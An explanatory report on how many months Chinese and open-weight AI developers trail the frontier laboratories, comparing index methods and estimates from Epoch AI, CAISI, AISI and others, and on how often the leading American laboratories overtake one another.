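# How quickly rival AI developers catch up when the leader slows down

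## What does it mean to be six months behind?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Most are large language models, programs that take in and produce text, images or computer code. A handful of companies build them, and some researchers, officials and company heads want those companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. Deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities for this reason, without necessarily stopping it, is called *pacing*.

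The standard objection to a slowdown is that rivals will not join in. As Gan (2026) puts it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a government that restrains its own industry may lose its technological lead to a foreign programme. Gan, an economist, cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, among those who raise the objection. Anyone who proposes a slowdown therefore has to say how many months of lead it would use up. People usually cite a figure such as "the Chinese laboratories are six months behind", which means that those laboratories can now do what the leader could do six months ago. This figure doesn't measure how long the leader could pause before they caught up, which is the time a slowdown would use up.

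### Leaders and followers at the end of 2026

The *leader* at any date is the developer, or group of developers, with the most capable models. At the end of 2026, that means three American companies, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Artificial Analysis (2026) tests AI models and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the index, and Google came next. All three companies released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

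The order of developers depends on how their models are compared. On Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google was in the top three places in the week to 22 November, Meta (also American) was fourth, and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

A *follower* is a developer that matches the leader's earlier level some months later, and a fast follower does so within about a year. The closest followers outside the United States are the Chinese developers Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, DeepSeek, Z.ai with GLM, and Alibaba with Qwen. Most of them publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The American leaders' best models are mostly *closed*, meaning that the developers keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet.

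Chinese models and open-weight models overlap only in part, though people often treat them as the same thing. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out in November, is closed. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched the stronger, closed GPT-5, according to release dates listed by the research institute Epoch AI. A model may also be called open-weight before its developer has published the weights. The best open-weight entry on the October index was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46 points to the leader's 58, but Moonshot had yet to publish its weights. The best model available to download scored 32.

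### How a model is made

What a model can do depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside its neural network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Developers set these numbers in two main stages. In *pretraining*, they run a huge amount of text through the network and have it predict each next word fragment. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. Pretraining takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is poor at following instructions.

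In *reinforcement learning*, the developer gives the model tasks that a program or another model can grade, such as writing code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and the algorithm shifts the parameters towards what the high-scoring attempts had in common. Much of the recent progress in mathematics, programming and long multi-step tasks came from this stage. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers usually add a shorter round of training on examples of good answers.

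A stronger model can supply those examples and grades cheaply. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer can do this by sending questions to a rival's public service and training on the answers. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, would also count having the stronger model judge the weaker one's answers. Distillation is one part of *diffusion*, which covers all the ways the leader's advances speed up the follower, including published methods. A follower's *own research* is the progress it would make with nothing to learn from the leader.

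### Lag and capability gap

*Lag* is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now, measured in months. The *capability gap* is the difference between the leader's and the follower's capabilities today, measured in points on some scale. Commentators often switch between the two, though the same lag can mean a small gap or a large one, depending on how much the leader has improved in that time.

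Take June 2026. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, worked from a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis index on 17 June, when the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 51 points. The earliest closed model to have scored 51 or more was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from early March. The lag is then a subtraction:

lag = D − T

where D is the release date of the follower's model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. It came to 3.4 months. On the same day the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, stood at 60, so the capability gap was 9 points. That is roughly everything the leaders had gained since GPT-5.4.

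The 9-point gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 does not affect the lag. GLM-5.2 would still have been 3.4 months behind if Fable 5 had scored 55 or 80. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only about a week before GLM-5.2 came out, which widened the capability gap but did not change the lag. The lag can therefore be short even when the capability gap is large, particularly just after the leader has released a much better model.

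A month of lag is a larger capability gap when the leader is moving faster. Gan's model gives an extreme case, in which AI systems increasingly do AI research. It measures progress on a scale from 0 (AI automates the engineering side of machine learning) to 1 (AI surpasses human scientists in every field). A leader at full speed takes 18 months to cross the scale, but needs about 15 of them to get halfway. A follower three months behind is therefore half the scale behind when the leader reaches the end. Three months after the start, the same lag is a gap of only about 4% of the scale, by Gan's equations. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, but a constant lag means a growing capability gap whenever the leader is speeding up.

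### How an index turns many tests into one number

Lag and capability gap are both calculated from points on the Artificial Analysis index, which is a weighted average of test scores. Version 5, launched on 27 October 2026, combines nine tests. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and a general category that covers factual knowledge and reasoning. The largest coding test has 132 tasks from real software projects and measures whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change.

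Artificial Analysis picks the index's tests and weights by hand, and replaces tests as models approach the maximum score. When it moved to version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, because open-weight models did much worse on the new tests. Scores from June, which come from version 4.1, can't be compared with scores from November. Artificial Analysis also re-scored only the newest models, so Globaia, a site that charts the AI race back to 2023, stopped using the index.

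Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, to get round this problem. It borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are at the same time. The formula, as Epoch AI gives it, is

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of test b, and α_b is the test's slope. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, the bracket is zero and the expected score is 50%. On a test with a steep slope, a few points of capability take a model from near zero to near full marks, and outside that narrow range the test is little help in telling which of two models is better. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the formula matches the models' actual scores as closely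 as possible.

A statistical fit can combine the tests into a single scale only because enough models have taken two or more of them. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 92% on a set of school-level math word problems and 1% on a mock competition exam. GPT-5 scored 91% on the same exam and 27% on FrontierMath. The school problems are too easy to rank models newer than GPT-4, and FrontierMath is too hard to rank models much older than GPT-5.

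The scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index began, Epoch estimated that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. Epoch recalculates all scores as new results arrive, so old scores change slightly. A more serious weakness, shared by the Artificial Analysis index, is that developers can train towards well-known public tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, both the lag and the capability gap are larger than the index shows.

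### Why the lag jumps about

Developers improve their models more or less continuously, but outsiders see the progress only when a model comes out. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November. Only some of those moved the frontier. Between releases, a follower's public capability stays flat as time passes.

The measured lag can grow between releases even when the leading open-weight model stays the same. The engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks open-weight models on the Progress Index, a separate Artificial Analysis scale designed to stay consistent over time. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) gives his figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the day Moonshot published the model's weights, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight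 model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. If Moonshot had released a successor on 4 December, the lag would have dropped overnight, perhaps by weeks.

Lags are also hard to measure because no two models score exactly the same. In July 2026, scaling01 placed Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score between those of two OpenAI models from February and March. The lag is 4.4 months counting from the March model and 5.3 counting from the February one. Fitting smooth trend lines through the Chinese and American releases gives 6.1 months. scaling01 prefers the trend lines, which are steadier, but they also smooth over any real break in the trend. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to short coding and office-style tasks, the same model was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. To be checkable, a claim that a developer is "six months behind" needs a date, an index and a rule for handling scores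 that don't match exactly.

### Internal lead

All of these dates are release dates. A developer's own staff have its next model earlier, and the *internal lead* is the number of months by which its unreleased models are ahead of its released ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is one of the few models for which both dates are known. Employees had access from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic launched it six weeks later, on 7 April. Six weeks is only an approximate lead because, as scaling01 notes, the February version may have differed from the launched one.

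Followers have unreleased models too, so what matters is the difference:

true lag = public lag + leader's internal lead − follower's internal lead

If the public lag is five months, and the leader holds models for two months before release while the follower holds them for one, the true lag is six months. scaling01 thinks that longer safety testing at American companies could add about a month to the true lag in this way. A leader that keeps building at full speed but starts holding models longer will seem to lose ground on every public index, and scaling01 suspects that this explains some of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up in July. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies seldom say when a model was ready.

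### Catch-up time

*Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped now. It is a forecast that depends on the follower's future speed, whereas lag can be measured from past results, though the figure varies somewhat with the choice of index.

The simplest way to estimate when a follower will catch up is to extend its trend line. scaling01 put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI and found that the Chinese trend reaches that level on 7 March 2027. That is eleven months after the launch of Mythos Preview and nearly eight after the launch of Kimi K3, which was about five months behind at the time. The estimate has an important flaw, because the Chinese trend comes from years in which the leaders kept advancing and giving followers new things to copy. If the leaders stopped, followers would run out of new things to copy, and their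 progress would probably slow.

Gan's model splits the follower's speed into its own research and diffusion. Diffusion is proportional to the capability gap, so it fades as the follower closes in. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them, so they are not evidence that real followers would need twice their lag. A more informative result is that catch-up time falls to 4.4 months when Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader and keeps the lag at six months.

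## How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Opponents of a slowdown often point to how short the lag is. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Researchers' measurements of the lag range from three to ten months, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they measured.

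Several of the estimates use the ECI, Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI published a figure for open-weight models in October 2025 and updated it in May 2026. Epoch AI has a separate figure for Chinese models.

The US and British governments run their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones in 2025, and CAISI (2026) tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models' hacking ("cyber") skills.

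Outside government, *How far behind are open models* (Ihle and colleagues, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, combined results from 17 tests. Lyptus Research estimated the gap for cyber tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The most recent figures are in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November 2026, which also cites a newer estimate by Epoch.

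| Source | Followers | Tests | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | ECI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 tests | September 2025 | No figure in months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 tests in five domains | May 2026 | 8 months |
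| Ihle and colleagues | Open-weight models | 8 private and 9 public tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months (private), 4 to 6 (public) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open-weight models | 291 cyber tasks | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, against Claude Opus 5.5 | Not stated | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

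### Open-weight or Chinese

Epoch AI's estimates of a 3-month lag for open-weight models and a 7-month lag for Chinese models cover almost the same years on the same index. They differ mainly because the best open-weight models were American for part of that time. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level on the ECI with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and Epoch AI counts the open-weight gap as closed until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Chinese developers were further behind. When Ihle and colleagues repeated their analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the lags were nearly the same as for all open-weight models from July 2024 onwards, but notably longer before then.

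The best open-weight models and the best Chinese models have since become almost the same group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 141 on the ECI when it was published in August 2025, but Alibaba had released a version of Qwen3 that scored 146 less than two weeks earlier. Chinese developers' closed models were not much better than the open-weight ones. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview scored 150, slightly below Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 152. For 2026, the lag for open-weight models is therefore in practice the lag for Chinese ones, and the seven-month average partly reflects how far behind China was in 2023 and early 2024.

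Someone worried that a slowdown would let a rival country take the lead needs the Chinese figure. The open-weight figure indicates how soon anyone can run a capable model with its safeguards removed. AISI treats it as the months that people defending computer networks have to prepare before today's best hacking capabilities become available to everyone.

### When has a follower caught up?

Each study uses its own rule for deciding when a follower has matched an earlier leader, and the choice of rule can change the estimated lag by months.

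In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date.

To decide whether a model was "not significantly better," Epoch redrew its collection of test scores at random many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted how often the open-weight model came out ahead. It considered the open-weight model caught up if that happened in at least 5% of the redraws. This rule is generous, because a model that is probably somewhat worse can still pass. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six.

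Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, already five months old, had 153.5. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 had not yet caught up, so it was at least five months behind at release. But the uncertainty on both scores is several points wide, so a rule that allows for small gaps can treat the two models as level.

The October 2025 figure came from a slightly different calculation. Epoch drew separate lines for the best closed and best open-weight models over time, then averaged the time gap between them across all the ECI levels that both had reached. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Four months is well inside that interval, so the change from one study to the next is weak evidence that the lag grew.

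Both studies could also miss recent models, because Epoch only scores a model once enough public results exist. In 2025, Epoch warned that its estimate of the current gap was probably too large because it had not yet scored several new open-weight models. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro still had no score a month after its release.

Ihle and colleagues used thresholds instead. They divided each test into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a step and the first open-weight model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several steps on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The first model to cross a step has often had a lucky run, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so this method tends to overstate the lag.

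All these studies count from release dates, so they leave out internal leads. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch's seven months and adds two months for internal leads, partly because Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out. The two months are the author's personal estimate, about twice what scaling01 allows.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

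In its first comparison, in September 2025, CAISI reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every test and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI didn't estimate the lag in months until its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which converted the scores into time.

CAISI committed to a set of tests before it knew the results. The nine it reports cover cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran V4 Pro on rented cloud machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings. On multi-step tasks with tools, it gave every model the same supporting software and limit on how much text it could process. To check that its setup had not degraded the model, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

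It then fitted a simpler relative of the formula behind the ECI:

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

Here p_ij is the probability that model i solves task j, θ_i is the model's capability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. Unlike Epoch's formula, CAISI's works with single tasks and has no slope, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. The fit gives equal weight to the five domains, and to the tests within each domain.

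CAISI reports model capabilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

Finally, CAISI converted points into months by plotting 35 models by release date and fitting one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The American line is about eight months ahead. Similarly, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

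DeepSeek's own technical report gives a very different impression. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

The difference comes mainly from three of CAISI's nine tests. V4 Pro scored 32% to Opus 4.6's 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hard hacking challenges; 44% to 60% on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language; and 46% to 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. On the other six tests, it was within five percentage points of Opus 4.6, and it did better on four of them.

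The result depends heavily on weighting the domains equally. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but together they count for one fifth of the total. The hacking test and the puzzles count for a fifth each because each is the only test in its domain, and PortBench counts for a tenth because it is half of software engineering. The three tests where V4 Pro did worst therefore carry half the weight. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics and science could conclude from the same data that DeepSeek was about two months behind, while someone who cared about autonomous hacking would conclude that it was much further behind.

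### The dispute over held-out tests

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are *held-out* tests, whose questions developers have not been able to study. Developers can train towards a public test, and its questions or answers may also end up in a model's training data. CAISI thinks V4 Pro looks strong on public tests and weaker on held-out ones because held-out tests measure its ability more accurately.

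Critics have questioned CAISI's neutrality. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre probably has its own political agenda. There are grounds for this suspicion, since CAISI's work on Chinese models follows from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and when CAISI released the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

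In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a Hacker News discussion, one commenter thought DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests. The commenter also noted a less charitable reading, that the US government had found American models best on tests only it can run. Nobody outside the government can rerun PortBench to check. Such tests also involve a lot of software that can go wrong, and a tester who looks harder for bugs when a favoured model fails will bias the result unintentionally. The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese government evaluation had favoured Chinese models.

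CAISI's precautions partly address this concern. If CAISI chose the tests beforehand, it could not have picked them to suit the result. Reproducing the GPQA-Diamond score also makes a gross configuration error unlikely, and ARC-AGI-2 comes from an independent organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. None of this rules out a subtler problem with PortBench.

Better evidence comes from Håvard Tveit Ihle and colleagues, who have no connection to the US government. They collected about 110 data points from eight private tests and nine public ones. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Only one of the private tests, ARC-AGI-2, is also on CAISI's list. Ihle runs another of the private tests himself, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

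These figures may overstate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own servers and use other companies that host the open-weight model. Those companies sometimes run it slightly wrong, which lowers its score and lengthens the measured lag, particularly on private tests. Closed models may also have had an advantage, because OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that counts as private here, and closed developers' servers receive the ARC puzzles whenever somebody tests their models. If that raised the closed models' scores, they crossed the thresholds too early and the lag looks longer than it was. A separate limitation is that Claude Opus 4.7 made the first judgement on which data points to accept. It was overruled in some cases, always to let more data in.

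Exaggeration by Chinese companies doesn't explain the difference well. SPAR Research (2026) compared 194 scores reported by developers with independent results for the same models. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, and this gap did not differ statistically significantly between American and Chinese developers. However, the comparison can't show whether a developer trained its model towards the test questions, because a model trained that way also scores well when an independent tester runs it.

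A developer's choice of which results to publish also has a large effect on how far behind its model appears. Moonshot chose 35 tests for Kimi K3's launch in July 2026. By scaling01's count, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. It beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model, on 12. scaling01's estimates on the ECI still put Kimi K3 four to six months behind.

The held-out results are probably more relevant to a race, because a laboratory needs models that can do new work to overtake the leader. Ihle and colleagues speculate that the lag on real tasks is even larger, because the big closed laboratories have more business customers to learn from. The public-test figures of three or four months are best treated as a lower bound, but the eight-to-ten-month figure from the private tests may be a month or two too high, because most of the known flaws in those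 tests inflate it.

### Hacking skills

Governments worry most about the lag in hacking, which is also the domain that the British institute, AISI, has tested in the most detail. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need a decade of security experience, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

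The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in order across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best hacking model of its time.

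The lag was longer on the long task than on the short ones. AISI gives the long task less weight because it has only a few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than the results suggest.

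Other estimates of the lag on cyber tasks are similar. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months. In June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, spoke of five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

All these figures describe how long followers took to match older models, and in April 2026 the leaders made an unusually large jump. AISI counts Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest advances in hacking ability it has seen, and warns that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. Early evidence comes from Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested together on 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the American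 leaders.

### Why some comparisons show almost no gap

While CAISI was reporting an eight-month lag, other comparisons showed Chinese models nearly level with American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

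In late May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. Epoch AI notes that a gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Expressing the gap as 5% makes it sound smaller than it is, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

Easy tests have a similar effect. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI had seven American and Chinese models build an online coffee shop from the same instructions. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The models differed mainly in price: Claude Fable 5 cost $48.99 for the job, Kimi K3 $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max $4.08. A company that needs such a site has good reason to choose the cheapest model, but the job was too easy to reveal much about the lag. CAISI's mathematics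 tests have the same problem, because every model it lists scored 90% or more.

### Is the lag shrinking or growing?

Researchers disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking, partly because they start measuring from different dates. It fairly clearly narrowed at first. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek R1 matched o1-preview in 4.3 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap narrowing over two years to between four and eight months.

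The trend since January 2025 is less clear. Ihle and colleagues found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since on both private and public tests. They find this agreement somewhat reassuring because the two sets share no tests. CAISI's trend lines also diverge. However, The Decoder noted that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index stayed roughly constant over the same period. In cyber tasks, the lag shrank from six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026.

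These findings conflict less than they seem to. R1 caught up exceptionally quickly, so almost any series that starts there will appear to grow. AISI's series starts with the models of 2025, when followers were further behind on hacking, and ends with only two models. The results since early 2025 fit a lag of about four to eight months with no clear trend, which varies with the tests used and with who has released a model lately. The estimates from autumn 2026 are in the same range. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months across dozens of tests, ChinaTalk gives six to seven, and Epoch gives six to seven for GLM-5.3.

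In November 2026 several news reports suggested that the gap was about to widen. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. Tom's Hardware started from that estimate and wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The US had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases as a result. American companies had also made their models harder to distil, which was reportedly causing trouble for DeepSeek.

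Nine months is a forecast of the lag if defences against distillation hold the Chinese laboratories back. Nobody has measured a lag that long for the newest models. The gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leader on the Artificial Analysis index grew from 12 points to 18 in a month, but almost all of the increase came from the release of Claude Fable 5.2, which did not change the lag in time. Sebastian Raschka put the lag at 93 days on 3 December. From there, it would reach nine months only if no open-weight developer improved on Kimi K3.1 Pro until June 2027.

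## How quickly do the leading laboratories overtake one another?

The four-to-eight-month lag described in the last section is between the leaders and the open-weight and Chinese developers behind them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are usually much closer to one another. If only one of them slowed down, at least one of the others would probably overtake it long before a follower did.

### Who has held the record

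In July 2026 Epoch AI counted how many days each top-scoring model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had led before another model beat its score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of those leads, at 98 days.

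An Epoch AI table with scores as of 1 September 2026, which names the company behind each model, lists 17 records after GPT-4's. In eight cases OpenAI beat an earlier OpenAI model, so the record passed from one company to another nine times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes an earlier Epoch count, also of 17, as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch was counting models, including those that beat a model from the same company.

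| Company in front | From | Overtaken by | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 16 |
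| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 180 |

After GPT-4, the median time in the lead was about eleven weeks for a company and seven for a model. Epoch's July figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro came out six days earlier, which changes two rows slightly but not the median. OpenAI held the record for about 80% of the time between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic and Google each took it from OpenAI twice before June 2026, and OpenAI won it back within twelve weeks each time. It did so again after Claude Fable 5. By 16 September, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, according to Epoch AI.

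### How long three records lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, on 7 August 2025. No other company beat that score until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153, on 18 November. If OpenAI had released nothing after GPT-5 and Google had kept to its schedule, OpenAI would have led for 103 days.

Google's own record lasted only 23 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155. OpenAI had probably done most of the work on that model by the time Gemini 3 Pro came out, so Google's real lead may have been shorter than the gap between the release dates.

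The change of leader in June 2026 was too small to distinguish from a tie. Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro, and Epoch announced that it had beaten the older model by 161 points to 160, ProPakistani reported. In the data behind Epoch's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, and in the September data Claude Fable 5 led by 0.8. The lead flipped because Epoch routinely recalculates old scores, and each score is uncertain by about three points either way.

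Near-ties are common among the top models. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, which no other company beat for 216 days, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points after 84 days. Epoch treats any increase as a new leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. That adjustment is right for measuring how long a model stayed unbeaten. A company thinking about slowing down needs the opposite adjustment, which shortens leads by counting a rival as caught up once it is roughly level.

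The order also depends on the tests. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on 4 September 2026, while it was revising some of its tests, and had them tied on 9 September. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed in software engineering. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which had been tied for the lead ten weeks earlier.

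### The crowd behind the leader

Epoch's record covers only first place. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) also studied lower-ranked models, using users' votes from Arena. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, and they focused on eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Arena converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their match-ups.

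Raman and colleagues wanted to know whether developers improve more in the categories where they trail. They took 12 developers with enough releases and fitted this equation:

Δθ = η + γ + βg + ε

Δθ is how much a developer's rating in one category rose with a new release, and g is how far the developer trailed its best rival in that category beforehand. η is the developer's usual improvement in the category, γ is the change shared by all developers in that category and quarter, and ε is the remainder. The number of interest is β, the additional improvement associated with each point of gap.

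The estimated coefficient was 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.12. For example, a developer that trails by 60 points in coding can expect to gain 4.8 points more from its next release than if it trailed by 50. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and strongest among weaker models.

Some of this could be luck, since a model with an unluckily low rating seems to have fallen behind and its successor then seems to catch up. Raman and colleagues tested for this and concluded that noise alone doesn't explain the pattern. The 0.48 coefficient doesn't mean that developers close half the gap with every release, because the leader releases new models too and the γ term removes the progress that everyone makes together. The coefficient also doesn't show why trailing developers gain more. They might be copying the leader, or the improvements they have yet to make might be easier.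 The study's theoretical model relies on the second explanation, in the form of diminishing returns to investment, but Raman and colleagues don't claim that their data prove it.

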